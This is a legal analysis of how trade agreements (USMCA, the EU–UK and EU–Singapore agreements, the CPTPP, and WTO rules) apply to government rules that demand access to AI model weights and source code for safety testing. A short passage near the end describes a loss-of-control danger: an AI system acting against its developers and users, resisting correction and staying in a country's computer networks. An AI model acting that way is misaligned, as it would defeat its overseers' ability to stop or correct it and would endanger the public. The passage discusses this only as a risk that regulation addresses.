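The inspection rule covers source code as well as weights, so it could breach these clauses even if they don't protect weights. Under the EU–UK clause, an order to show a British developer's code would fall within the ban. Under the other four, the complainant would also have to show that the order was a condition of import, sale or use. A government could avoid most of this legal risk by limiting its orders to weights. Its evaluators could run and alter the model through tools the developer had installed, without reading the tools' source code. On the better reading, that version of the rule would breach none of the five clauses.

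By contrast, the deposit rule is clearly a condition of release, but its text requires only weights. If in practice it forced developers to hand over the source code of the software that runs the weights, a panel would probably still treat it as a demand for source code. The regulator could reduce this risk by accepting a compiled program, or by using publicly available software where the model works with it.

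A developer could instead describe the model's design in writing, and that description would not be source code. Under USMCA, though, a complainant could argue that the description gives access to an algorithm that the developer's code also expresses. The India–UK footnote expressly rules out that argument, but USMCA has no equivalent. A deposit rule is therefore safest under the clauses that don't mention algorithms, especially if the developer can choose how to make its weights usable.

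The EU regulation resembles the inspection rule on this point. A decision that demanded both code and weights from a British or Singaporean developer would fall under the EU's own treaties even if those treaties don't protect weights. The Commission's trade officials saw a similar problem while the AI Act was being drafted. Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* describes an internal note of April 2021 in which they asked the Act's drafters to narrow its wording on source code. They wanted to remove a reference to "full" access and to allow access only to check whether a high-risk system met the Act's requirements.

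## When may regulators see code despite the ban?

The EU trade officials who asked for narrower wording in the AI Act wanted it to fit a permission in the EU–UK agreement that lets regulators demand source code for certain purposes. USMCA and the EU's agreements with Singapore and India contain similar permissions. These are more useful to regulators than the general exceptions because they mostly have no necessity test or chapeau. In USMCA's digital trade chapter, for example, the data flows article allows a restriction only if it is necessary for a legitimate aim, avoids arbitrary discrimination and goes no further than the aim requires. The permission in the source code article has none of these conditions, so a regulator that stays within it does not have to prove that black-box testing would have been inadequate.

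The better reading is that weights are not source code, so the permissions matter mainly when an order demands code as well as weights. If a panel decided that "source code" includes weights, it would ordinarily give the term the same meaning in the permissions as in the ban, so regulators could demand weights on the same terms as code.

### How far each permission reaches

| | USMCA Art. 19.16(2) | EU–UK Art. 207(3)(b) | EU–Singapore Art. 11(3)(a) | CPTPP Art. 14.17 |
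|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand code | Regulatory bodies and judicial authorities | Regulatory bodies | Regulatory, law enforcement, judicial and conformity assessment bodies | Nobody; a government may only order changes to code |
| For what purpose | A "specific" investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court proceeding | Laws related to "the protection of public safety with regard to users online" | Investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement or court proceedings, to secure compliance with laws that have legitimate aims | None |
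| When | Not stated | Not stated | Before or after sale | Not applicable |
| Safeguards against disclosure | Required | Required | Required | Not applicable |

The EU–Singapore agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, has the widest permission. It covers both "transfer" and "access", before or after sale, and a footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the aims that count. The inspection rule and any demand for code that comes with the deposit rule fit it easily. The demand must still help to secure compliance with a law, so a government that only wanted to learn what a model can do would not qualify. As under GATS Article XIV(c), it would need a separate safety duty for the test to enforce.

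The EU–UK permission has a narrower purpose but looser procedure. It does not require a specific investigation, so a regulator could use it for routine testing. However, the phrase "with regard to users online" limits what the testing can be for. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would clearly qualify, but testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen might not, because such a model mainly endangers people who are not its users. The regulator would argue that "public safety" means the safety of the public, and that the danger comes from what users do online. The complaining government would point to the EU–Singapore footnote, which lists online safety and AI safety as separate aims, although a later treaty with a different partner is weak evidence of what the EU and the UK meant. A panel could rule either way on weapons-related testing.

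Under the CPTPP, governments may require a company to modify its source code to comply with the law but may not require access to it, according to the Oxford policy brief *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024). The power to order changes is a weak argument for access, because a regulator can find a fault by testing how the software behaves and then order the company to fix it. A government that demanded code under the CPTPP would therefore have to show that the software was not mass-market, that the demand was not a condition of sale, or that a general exception applied.

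The deposit rule has a further problem under all three permissions, which cover demands made by a regulator or a similar body. If the statute requires every developer to deposit its model, a complainant could argue that the legislature, not a regulator, is making the demand. A government could avoid this problem by having its regulator order each developer to deposit its model.

### Can a routine test be a "specific" examination?

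The inspection rule fits the USMCA wording well, since each order names one model and gives reasons. The wording is harder to apply to tests that every model must undergo before release. "Specific" could mean only that the regulator must identify the examination it wants the code for, or it could mean that the regulator needs a particular reason to suspect the developer.

In a May 2026 article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, takes the stricter view that regulators can see code only after harm has occurred and someone has complained. The article compares this to a trade agreement that stopped Health Canada from inspecting how companies make drugs.

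The text is less restrictive than that. It lists "inspection" and "examination" as well as "investigation", and the first two do not imply a complaint. Food inspectors and bank examiners regularly visit businesses they do not suspect of anything. The stricter view has some support because the text also lets regulators make a company "preserve" its code, and authorities usually order companies to preserve evidence when a case is likely. But the list also includes enforcement actions and court proceedings, so "preserve" can refer to those without limiting inspections and examinations.

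Even on the more generous reading, a code demand attached to the deposit rule would probably fail. The ban covers demands that a government makes as a condition of sale. If a demand on every developer before release counted as a series of specific examinations, the permission would cancel most of the ban. The word "specific" must exclude some demands, and a standing duty on all developers is the clearest candidate. A regulator would have a better case if it decided on each model separately and stated what it wanted to find out and when the examination would end. It could still issue the order before release, because the permission does not limit when an order may be made.

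Jones and colleagues report a similar criticism, that American agreements allow access only case by case and leave no room for oversight before harm occurs. They prefer the UK–Ukraine digital trade agreement, which permits access "in furtherance of" an investigation, inspection or examination and omits the word "specific". They think this wording allows checks in advance as well as remedies afterwards.

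Their reading weakens Kushe's argument that the EU–India agreement's permissions are reactive and give regulators no standing power to audit high-risk systems before release. As Kushe describes them, those permissions also cover inspections and examinations, much like the UK–Ukraine text. Kushe also complains that the EU keeps strong powers at home while India gives them up, but the ban binds both sides, so the EU would need the same permission to see an Indian developer's code.

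Kushe's practical point about changing models is stronger. Developers often update their models' weights, so Kushe wants treaties to define a fixed version of a system for regulators to audit. Otherwise, the model a developer deposits before release may differ from the one its customers use a few months later.

### Does a private evaluator count as a regulator?

USMCA lets a regulator require a company to make code available "to the regulatory body", a term the chapter does not define. A panel would probably accept an outside expert whom the regulator hires and supervises, because the examination would still be the regulator's. The case is weaker for the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifier, because the developer hires the verifier and the bill gives the verifier its own right to materials, so the code would not go to a regulatory body. The Commerce Department could ask for supporting materials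 itself, but that would not justify the verifier's access. The bill's revenue and spending thresholds probably exclude every Canadian and Mexican company, so this problem is more likely to arise if another government adopts the same approach.

The EU–UK wording is more flexible because it requires only a demand "by a regulatory body" and does not restrict who may receive the code. A regulator could order a developer to open its code to a named private evaluator. A statute that gave a private verifier access without a regulator's order would be harder to defend.

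In the EU–Singapore agreement, "conformity assessment bodies", which check whether products meet legal requirements, expressly include non-governmental bodies that exercise powers delegated by the state. A licence alone may not count as delegation. A private verifier would have a good claim to be such a body if the law let it demand records and decide whether a developer had complied, but a weaker one if it only gave a paid opinion. The agreement also treats the acts of bodies with delegated powers as acts of the state, so a government could not evade the ban on demanding code by delegating that demand to a private company.

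Most Favoured Nation describes the Commission's internal note of April 2021, which shows how the EU understood the EU–UK permission. The trade officials did not object to source code access for "notified bodies", the independent auditors that EU countries authorise to assess products. Besides the narrower wording, they asked that the law bind the auditors to confidentiality, and the Commission made all the changes they requested. An internal note does not bind a panel, but the EU would find it awkward to take a narrower view of the permission in a dispute.

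Jones and colleagues find the UK–Ukraine text less clear, because it refers to "designated conformity assessment bodies" without defining them. They suggest describing the function instead, so that the permission covers any assessment by or on behalf of a regulator. They also point out that trade unions and consumer groups may want to examine a system before companies use it. The UK–Ukraine text does not cover these groups unless they fall within one of the listed categories.

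### What safeguards are enough?

The USMCA, EU–UK and EU–Singapore agreements all require safeguards against unauthorised disclosure, but none specifies what the safeguards must be, and no panel has ruled on the requirement. At a minimum, the people who see the code should be legally bound to keep it secret and face penalties if they don't. Under a USMCA footnote, disclosure to a regulator must not be taken to harm the code's status as a trade secret, which protects the developer's legal position but does not prevent theft.

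The inspection rule should meet the requirement, because the evaluator takes no copy and must keep what it learns confidential. Under the deposit rule, any code that accompanies the weights sits on the evaluator's computers, and a duty of secrecy would not stop a hacker from stealing it. A panel would probably want to know who could open the files, how the evaluator stored them and when it deleted them. If the panel treated weights as source code, it could reasonably expect stronger protection for them, since a thief who took both the weights and the code could run the whole product.

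Both the American proposals and the EU's rules leave gaps in their safeguards. Senate bill S. 2938 has no specific duty to protect the material collected, so the US government would have to rely on the general criminal law against federal employees disclosing trade secrets. USMCA does not require the safeguards to be in the same statute, but the criminal law covers leaks by officials, not theft by outsiders. In the EU, the Commission can make a developer switch off its logging during an evaluation. It would be in a stronger position if it kept its own secure log for that period.

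### Are the general exceptions still open?

A rule that falls outside a built-in permission may still qualify for a general exception. Article 32.1 of USMCA, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Exceptions and General Provisions* (2023), applies paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) of GATS Article XIV to the digital trade chapter. These cover public morals and order, life and health, and compliance with other laws.

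An annex to the digital trade chapter confirms the connection. In it, the three governments also agree that measures against online sex trafficking are necessary to protect public morals. They settled the necessity question for those measures before anyone brought a case, and they could do the same for AI testing.

Article 32.1 mentions the three paragraphs of GATS Article XIV but not its chapeau, whereas a footnote for the chapter on state-owned enterprises incorporates the whole article "including its footnotes". A regulator could therefore argue that the digital trade chapter leaves out both the chapeau and the GATS footnote that limits the public order exception to serious threats. The argument about the chapeau would almost certainly fail, because each paragraph finishes a sentence that begins in the chapeau and excuses nothing without it. The argument about the footnote is slightly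 better, but the footnote explains when a government may use the public order exception, so a panel would probably treat it as part of paragraph (a).

CPTPP Article 29.1 uses the same formula for that agreement's electronic commerce chapter. Article 14.2(5) also makes the source code duty subject to the exceptions and "non-conforming measures" in other chapters, as the official French text in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Chapitre 14* shows. Non-conforming measures are laws or sectors that a government has listed in an annex to exempt them from certain duties. Public Citizen's *TPP Ecommerce Chapter Analysis* points out that a government cannot add to its list without persuading the other parties. A new access rule would therefore benefit from the list only if an existing entry covered it.

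A complainant might argue that the general exceptions do not apply to a clause that has its own exception. USMCA gives this argument little support, because it applies the general exceptions to the whole digital trade chapter, including the data flows article, which also has its own exception. Article 29 of the EU–Singapore agreement likewise applies the general exceptions to the whole agreement.

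### Certification procedures in the EU texts

Under the EU–UK source code article, the general exceptions "apply" to measures "in the context of a certification procedure", in which a body checks a product against set requirements and approves it, often before it goes on sale. A complainant could infer that the exceptions do not cover other measures, such as an order to inspect a model already on the market. The words "for greater certainty" at the start of the paragraph make that reading unlikely, because treaty drafters use them to clarify a rule, not to change it. Article 199, which the paragraph cites, also keeps the exceptions available for the whole digital trade title.

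However, the wording suggests that the drafters expected the ban to cover demands for code during certification, since otherwise they would not have needed to mention exceptions. An EU or British certifier that wanted to see code would therefore have to pass the necessity test, unless its work fell under the permission for public safety online.

Under the EU–Singapore text, the exceptions "may apply". This wording probably makes no practical difference, because an exception applies only when a government meets its conditions. More importantly, conformity assessment bodies now have their own permission, so a certifier no longer has to rely on the general exceptions. The deposit rule would count as certification only if release required the evaluator's approval as well as handing over a copy.

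### Is there enough room for preventive audits?

*Digital Trade Agreements* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2025), a paper for the civil rights network EDRi, argues that exceptions are too unreliable to protect regulation in the public interest. It cites a count in which only 2 of 48 attempts to use the GATT and GATS exceptions succeeded. The count is a poor guide to a new rule's chances, because complaining governments choose which measures to challenge and are likely to pick those that are hardest to defend. It also doesn't cover the built-in permissions, which no panel has tested.

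The paper warns that the EU–Singapore ban could stop authorities from using Article 74(13) of the AI Act to see the code of high-risk systems. That seems unlikely, given the agreement's broad permission for regulators. The paper also criticises the vague words "proportionate and targeted", but they appear in the agreement's permission for competition authorities and do not limit safety testing.

EDRi argues more persuasively that legal uncertainty can discourage governments from regulating at all. The Commission narrowed its draft AI Act in 2021 before any government had complained, which supports this argument. But the change was modest, and the final Act still gives authorities access to code.

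Jones and colleagues would prefer to drop source code clauses and protect developers through trade secret rules. They argue that the clauses do little against forced disclosure because the governments that practise it have not signed them. Their second choice is a broad exemption for regulation, modelled on the one for personal data in the EU's agreements. This would be much stronger than the existing permission to demand code. The EU–Singapore text lets each side adopt the privacy measures it "deems appropriate", which leaves a panel little to review, whereas a government that demands code for AI safety has to show that it has met the permission's conditions.

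The Oxford brief quotes advice from Mitchell, Let and Tang for governments that must rely on the general exceptions in the meantime. The three scholars recommend that governments demand code only in exceptional, high-risk situations and state clearly the level of protection they want. The inspection rule could meet these conditions much more easily than the deposit rule, which applies to every model regardless of risk.

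Rahimian Bajgiran wants Canada to negotiate three changes to USMCA, two of which bear on AI testing. One would confirm that the existing exceptions cover necessary and non-discriminatory rules for high-risk AI, much as the annex does for laws against sex trafficking. The other would allow audits on a fixed schedule, without requiring suspicion. As proposed, it covers only labour and consumer regulators, so an evaluator testing for weapons capabilities would need wider wording.

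Industry groups see no need to loosen the rules. CCIA (2025) calls USMCA's digital commitments "remarkably durable and sufficiently flexible" and notes that other countries have since adopted similar ones. Their adoption is evidence that governments like the commitments, but it doesn't show that a regulator could audit a model before release. In the same filing, CCIA also asked for a new promise on weights, which would leave regulators with less flexibility than they have now. The think tank ITIF worries that permissions may be too wide, and in its *Comments to Global Affairs Canada Regarding a Possible Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) it urged Canada to avoid "backdoors" in source code disclosure.

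The USMCA governments can now settle the matter. The United States announced at the July 2026 joint review that it would not extend the agreement in its current form, although the agreement remains in force, as ITIF notes. ICPA lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible outcomes. The letter could confirm that regulators may test models before release or prevent them from doing so.

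### The agreement between the EU and Canada

Canada and the EU finished negotiating a separate digital trade agreement on 30 October 2026. Digital Watch's *EU and Canada begin negotiations on a digital trade agreement* had reported that they aimed, among other things, to prevent forced transfers of source code. They have not published the text. According to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026), it still needs legal review and translation into all EU languages before it goes to the Council and the European Parliament.

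Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) lists areas in which Canada will keep its ability to regulate, including privacy, cybersecurity and national security. AI safety is not on the list, but this is a government summary and does not show what the exceptions cover. Geist (2026), in *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects the agreement to follow the EU–Singapore model and says its text is probably months from publication.

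If Geist is right, Canadian regulators could demand code from a French developer before release as part of a routine compliance check. But they would still have to show that they needed an American developer's code for a "specific" examination.

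## Which WTO duties apply where there is no source code clause?

No agreement between the United States and the EU contains a source code clause. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to provide access to its model weights and the American government objected, the complaint would have to rest on the WTO agreements of 1994. None of these specifically forbids a government to demand code or weights, so the United States would have to show that the demand broke a more general obligation on services, product rules or trade secrets. An EU complaint about a law like S. 2938 would face the same difficulty.

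The table rates the possible claims. No panel has ruled on any of them against an AI rule, so the ratings are estimates.

| Duty | What the complainant must show | Against the inspection rule | Against the deposit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATS Article XVI (market access) | The rule works as a cap on suppliers or services | Very weak | Weak |
| GATS Article XVII (national treatment) | The rule puts foreign suppliers at a disadvantage | Weak, unless the regulator singles them out | Weak |
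| GATS Article VI (domestic regulation) | A licensing rule or technical standard is needlessly burdensome and was unforeseeable | Weak | Moderate |
| TBT Article 2.2 (goods only) | A product rule restricts trade more than necessary | Weak | Moderate |
| TBT Article 5 (goods only) | A product check is too strict, asks for too much or exposes secrets | Weak, unless it is part of product approval | Moderate, if release needs approval |
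| TRIPS Article 39 (trade secrets) | The law leaves secret information unprotected | Weak | Depends on the evaluator's security |

### Has the EU opened its market to hosted models?

Under GATS, a developer in California whose servers answer a prompt from Paris is supplying a service across the border. Each government has a schedule, an annex listing the sectors it has agreed to open, and the EU's schedule determines whether the duties on market access and national treatment apply to this service.

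GATS does not define "services", and governments may classify them as they like (Zhang, 2016, *Services Classification and Its Implications for Specific Commitments under the GATS*). In practice most use a list from the 1990s negotiations that refers to numbered categories in a United Nations product classification, the CPC. The EU's schedule, which the WTO circulated in 2019, makes commitments in the CPC's division for computer services, including software implementation, data processing and databases. For nearly every member state it covers, the schedule lists no limitations on services supplied from abroad or through a local subsidiary. Malta has made no commitments in this division, and a few other countries have narrower reservations.

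The division less clearly covers a hosted AI model, because the negotiators finished the classification long before such models existed. UN Statistics Division's *New issues requiring guidance in the Central Product Classification (CPC)* (2015) lists a similar dispute over cloud computing as unsettled. Some governments thought it was a new service, while others held that computer services rarely fall outside the existing categories. The later UN Statistics Division's *CPC, Version 2.1* has a category for software that customers run online, which describes a hosted model well, but it is only indirect evidence because the EU's schedule uses the older version.

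The EU would also find it awkward to argue that computer services had never included hosted software, because it has already set out what they include. In an offer during later services negotiations, the European Communities, as the EU was known at the WTO, attached an "Understanding" on the scope of the computer services division. It said the text clarified the division without changing it.

The EU's best reply relies on a footnote to its schedule, which excludes from the computer division other services that computer services such as application hosting make possible. If a chatbot gives medical advice, the EU could say that the relevant promise is the one on medical services, where most member states have promised nothing for supply from abroad. This argument is stronger for a specialised medical chatbot than for a general-purpose model, whose developer sells access without knowing what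 customers will ask. A panel would probably find that the EU has opened its market to hosted general-purpose models.

### Is a condition of release a "zero quota"?

Article XVI of GATS lists the market limits that a government may not impose in a sector it has opened, including limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas" and limits on the total quantity of a service. These provisions may be relevant to a safety testing rule because the Appellate Body held in *US – Gambling* that a ban can count as a quota of zero.

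None of the three federal statutes at issue contained a number, and the United States argued that a law without numbers could not be a numerical quota. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument. It reasoned that zero is a quantity, so a limit of zero is numerical. It also found that the words "in the form of" in Article XVI do not require a rigid formula, because some of the other limits in the same sentence, such as monopolies, can exist in effect as well as on paper. It also looked at guidelines that negotiators had used in 1993 to write their schedules, which gave a nationality requirement for suppliers as an example of a limit equivalent to a zero quota. The Appellate Body concluded that a complete ban on supplying a service breaches Article XVI if the government has fully opened that sector.

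The ruling drew heavy criticism. *A Gambling Paradox*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that a ban which treats domestic and foreign suppliers alike is not a quota. The Appellate Body declined to draw a general line between quantitative limits, which Article XVI covers, and qualitative limits, which it does not.

Sekine (2024), in a working paper on the AI Act and trade law, sees a possible breach of Article XVI wherever the Act keeps an AI service off the EU market. The argument is strongest for the practices that the Act prohibits outright. Soprana (2024) examines those prohibitions in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* and also finds potential for conflict with GATS. A duty to give access differs because any number of developers can comply and sell as much as they like.

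A complainant might try to use a second finding by the *US – Gambling* panel, that a government which has fully opened a sector may not ban even one means of delivering the service. The United States did not appeal that point separately. The complainant would argue that the deposit rule bans one way of supplying models, namely supplying them without a deposit. But "means of delivery" referred to things like mail and the internet. If every condition counted as a ban on supplying the service without meeting it, every licensing rule would be a zero quota, and the separate GATS article on licensing would cover almost nothing.

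The claim against the inspection rule is weaker still, because a developer that refuses an order pays a fine and stays on the market. Article XVI might matter if a developer could not lawfully comply, for example because its home government banned the export of weights. The deposit rule would then exclude every developer from that country, which looks more like a quota of zero. The regulating government would answer that the export ban had caused the exclusion.

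### Unequal treatment and needless burdens

A claim under Article XVII, the GATS article on national treatment, would face an initial difficulty because the AI Act makes no formal distinction between European and foreign developers. Sekine therefore assumes that the Act does not discriminate, but notes that a formally neutral rule can still discriminate in practice.

The United States would point out that most access orders will reach American companies, because most of the leading developers are American. That alone should not be enough to show discrimination, since the burden falls on whichever companies build the most capable models, including any European ones. Uneven enforcement would be better evidence, for instance if the Commission repeatedly demanded weights from American companies but accepted written answers from a European developer with a comparable model. The deposit rule makes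 this kind of favouritism harder, because every developer has to hand over a copy.

American developers could also complain that depositing weights with a foreign government worries them more than it worries local companies. This complaint would be difficult to sustain because, under a footnote to Article XVII, governments do not have to compensate for disadvantages that come simply from being foreign.

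Article VI deals with domestic regulation that treats everyone alike. Its fifth paragraph applies to licensing requirements, qualification requirements and technical standards in sectors that a government has opened. The complainant has to show that such a measure undermines the commitment, that it fails one of several criteria, and that nobody could reasonably have expected it when the government made the commitment. The most important criterion is that the measure must not be "more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service". The EU made its main commitments in 1994, when few people expected governments to ask for the internals of AI models, so the condition about expectations would help the United States.

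It is harder to determine which measures the article covers. Sekine relies on a definition from WTO negotiations, in which technical standards are measures that lay down the characteristics of a service or how a company supplies it. On that definition, the AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems is probably a technical standard. An order to show weights to an evaluator is not, because it changes neither the service nor how the developer supplies it. The deposit rule fits the article better because, much like a licensing requirement, a developer must satisfy it before releasing a model.

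A complainant could argue that a test for whether a model helps people make weapons has nothing to do with the "quality" of the service, because it protects the public rather than the customer. A panel would be unlikely to read the word so narrowly, because the preamble of GATS recognises governments' right to regulate for national policy objectives. If it did, the regulator could still rely on the general exceptions in Article XIV, which apply to all three of these GATS claims.

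### When does a model count as a good?

The TBT Agreement would give the United States a better starting point, because its duties include tests of whether a rule is excessive. But it covers only products, and WTO members have never settled whether software sent over the internet counts as a product.

The easiest case to classify is a physical product with a model inside it. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a staff report that disclaims any legal interpretation, names autonomous vehicles and robots as examples of new AI goods. Sekine also treats a robot as a good, but a chatbot as a service. Some products come in both forms, such as car navigation software that a driver can buy in a dedicated device or as a phone app. An open-weight model that customers download and run themselves is also hard to classify, because the customer ends up with a copy, as with a good, but nothing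 physical crosses the border.

*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* (Journal of World Trade) argues that treating generative AI as goods in general is untenable and analyses it as a service. According to Sekine, the EU has taken a similar position on digital products, siding with the governments that apply GATS even where a supplier could have sold the same thing in physical form.

The United States could respond that the EU's own AI Act treats AI systems largely as products and requires high-risk ones to carry the CE marking, the same label the EU requires on toys and machinery. That argument has some force for high-risk systems but less for Article 92, which concerns general-purpose models and requires no marking. How a legislature drafts a domestic law also does not determine what a treaty means. A panel would probably apply the TBT Agreement to AI inside physical goods and GATS to hosted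 models.

Meltzer (2023) proposes in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* that governments adopt new "TBT-style" commitments to base their AI rules on international standards. Such commitments would add little if the TBT Agreement already covered AI models in full.

### Is the demand stricter than it needs to be?

Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires, and a panel must consider the harm that could follow if the government failed to achieve that aim. Legitimate aims include national security and human health or safety, but the list is open. The complainant must prove a violation, which normally means proposing an alternative that would work as well. Complainants who challenged Australia's plain packaging for tobacco proposed alternatives such as higher taxes and a higher minimum age for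 buyers, but lost in 2020 because they had not proved their case.

The article covers only technical regulations, which are mandatory rules on a product's characteristics or how companies make it. A demand to see weights does not set a product characteristic. The United States could try to challenge the AI Act as a single regulation, which is how the Appellate Body treated the French asbestos decree. It would then have to show that the whole scheme was excessive, which is much harder than showing that one kind of access was. The deposit rule is more open to challenge because companies must hand over the weights to sell a product that contains a model.

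The rules on conformity assessment fit better. Under Article 5.1.2, an importing government may check a product only as strictly as necessary to be adequately confident that it complies. Under Article 5.2, the authority may request only the information it needs to assess the product and set fees. It must keep foreign companies' information as confidential as local companies', and confidential enough to protect their legitimate commercial interests.

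The rules in Article 5 apply where a government requires positive assurance that a product meets a standard. The inspection rule requires no such assurance if the regulator only investigates a model already on sale. The deposit rule requires a copy before release but does not require the model to pass a test, so it too could fall outside Article 5. It would come within the article if the law set a safety standard and made release depend on the evaluator's approval. But a regulator that avoids Article 5 by setting no safety standard may be unable to use the exception for enforcing other laws in GATS Article XIV(c), which works only if there is a separate safety duty to enforce.

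One of the AI Act's provisions on weight access clearly falls within Article 5. Annex VII allows a notified body certifying a high-risk system to examine the trained model, including its parameters, which are essentially its weights. The body must make a reasoned request, and must first have exhausted other reasonable ways of checking and found them insufficient. Requiring less intrusive checks first is a good defence under Articles 5.1.2 and 5.2.

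A deposit requirement tied to approval would be harder to defend. The authority would have to explain why it needed a copy from every developer and why its storage was secure enough to protect their commercial interests. Ko (2026), an official at South Korea's trade ministry, writes in a Korean-language article that the drafters of the TBT rules had static, tangible goods in mind. The rules are poorly suited to software that changes after approval. A developer could deposit a copy and then update the product, which would weaken the claim that the copy gave the authority adequate confidence.

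### What have governments said about AI rules at the WTO?

Governments often raise concerns about another country's product rules in the TBT Committee, where all WTO members can discuss them, before considering a formal case. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements*, counted 47 such concerns about digital products up to the summer of 2025. Sixteen were about EU rules, of which China raised 14 and the United States two.

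One of China's concerns, about the proposed AI Act, initially had eight points, including a complaint that the definition of an AI system was too broad. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. China later dropped this complaint, but the definition in the final Act was still broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU explained its choices without taking much input from others. None of the concerns he describes is about access to weights.

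The episode has some bearing on whether AI is a good. Earlier respondents sometimes objected that the TBT Agreement did not cover the digital matter under discussion, but Lachmann finds that more recent ones, including the EU over the AI Act, no longer raise this objection. This is weak evidence, because a government can discuss a rule in the committee without accepting that the agreement applies. China, for example, once said it had notified a data rule only as a gesture of goodwill.

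A concern can also be an early sign of a dispute. Of the 57 disputes that involved the TBT Agreement, 11 led to findings under it, and governments had also raised all 11 in the committee. Most concerns never become formal disputes. Governments raised China's cybersecurity and encryption laws more than 25 times each between 2017 and late 2025, but neither led to one.

The agreement also requires governments to notify others of certain draft rules that may significantly affect trade. Azevedo (2025) examines this duty as a way to limit conflicts between national AI laws. A government planning a deposit rule for products that contain AI could use the notification period to learn whether foreign developers would accept an alternative.

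### Does secret access breach trade secret protection?

Article 39 of TRIPS requires governments to protect information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model meet all three conditions, but those of an open model aren't secret because anyone can download them.

The protection requires governments only to give the owner a way to prevent others from obtaining, using or disclosing the information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples. An evaluator who examines weights under a published law, and must keep them secret, is not engaged in a dishonest commercial practice. That would change if the government passed the weights to a local competitor, or if the law left the developer with no remedy when an evaluator did so.

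The article's third paragraph also supports the regulator. It requires governments that demand secret test data before approving new medicines or agricultural chemicals to protect the data against unfair commercial use. The drafters evidently accepted that a safety regulator may demand secret information as a condition of sale. The paragraph does not cover AI, but it would be odd to read the rest of the article as banning for software what this paragraph allows for medicines.

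*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* finds significant tensions between new national AI rules and TRIPS. For weight access, the tension is greatest under the deposit rule. Article 39 sets no cybersecurity standard, and a theft by outsiders does not in itself put the government in breach. But a developer might argue that a state fails to protect companies' most valuable secret if it compels them to hand it over and then stores it carelessly, though no panel has ruled on that argument.

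If a panel accepted this argument, the government could not fall back on the general exceptions in GATT and GATS, because they do not extend to other agreements and TRIPS has no equivalent. Article 8 of TRIPS lets governments adopt measures necessary to protect public health or promote the public interest, but only if those measures are consistent with TRIPS. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to let China use Article XX of GATT to excuse export duties that broke its terms of accession to the WTO, because the relevant paragraph of those terms did not refer to Article XX. The TBT Agreement has no general exceptions either, but this matters less because a rule that is no stricter than a legitimate aim requires does not breach Article 2.2.

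### Investment rules

Many investment treaties, and the investment chapters of agreements such as the CPTPP and USMCA, prohibit governments from requiring a foreign investor to transfer technology or "other proprietary knowledge" to a person in their territory. The deposit rule comes close to requiring such a transfer, but the inspection rule does not, because the weights stay where they are. For these provisions to apply, a developer would need an investment in the country, such as a subsidiary. Selling access from abroad would not normally be enough.

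The United States has no investment treaty with the EU as a whole, but it has older treaties with some member states, including Poland and Czechia. The CPTPP and USMCA bans also exempt rules that require disclosure of proprietary information in a way consistent with TRIPS Article 39. A deposit rule with strong secrecy duties could therefore satisfy their investment chapters for the same reason it satisfies TRIPS, while one with poor security could breach both.

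## Does AI safety count as a protected purpose, and how much proof of danger is needed?

If its access rule breaches a trade obligation, a government has to rely on the general exceptions, which do not mention artificial intelligence. It would have to describe the danger from AI in the treaties' terms, show that it designed the rule to address that danger, and offer evidence that the danger is real. Governments rarely have trouble naming a protected purpose, but since 2022 two WTO panels have rejected defences because they did not believe that the measure served the purpose the government named.

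### Which purpose fits which danger?

Biological misuse, in which a model could guide someone through making or spreading a dangerous pathogen, fits the exception for human life or health most easily. The exception does not require the traded product to be the direct cause of harm, so it can apply even though a criminal would cause the harm with the model's help. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the Appellate Body accepted that an import ban on retreaded tyres was necessary to protect health, although Brazil lost on the chapeau. The risk from the tyres was indirect, since discarded tyres collect rainwater, which lets mosquitoes that spread dengue fever breed.

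Cyber misuse fits less neatly under the protection of life. An attack that shuts down a hospital threatens lives, but one that empties bank accounts or copies a company's files does not. For thefts of money and data, a government could rely on public order or on its laws against fraud and hacking. GATT has no public order ground, so for AI inside physical goods the government could rely only on those laws.

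Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of its developers and users, who cannot stop or correct it. Which protected purpose applies depends on what the system could do. Damage to power or water supplies would threaten lives, and a system that nobody could remove from a country's computer networks would threaten public order. A government could plausibly describe the danger either way, but proving it would be much harder.

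Public morals are "standards of right and wrong conduct" that a community or nation maintains, according to the definition quoted in USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2025). These standards can differ between countries. The public morals exception suits a rule against models that produce images of child abuse. Arguing that a country's people regard mass murder as immoral would add nothing to the argument about life and health.

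| Danger | Life and health | Public order (GATS only) | Public morals | Compliance with other laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Strong | Strong | Possible but unnecessary | If a law sets a safety duty |
| Cyberattacks on essential services | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong, through computer crime laws |
| Theft of money or data | Weak | Arguable | Weak | Strong, through fraud and privacy laws |
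| Loss of control | Plausible, but hard to prove | Plausible, but hard to prove | Weak | If a law sets a safety duty |

The EU is well placed to use the compliance ground because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to check whether they have done so. The inspection rule and the deposit rule don't themselves require developers to assess and reduce these risks, so either would have to rely on another law that does.

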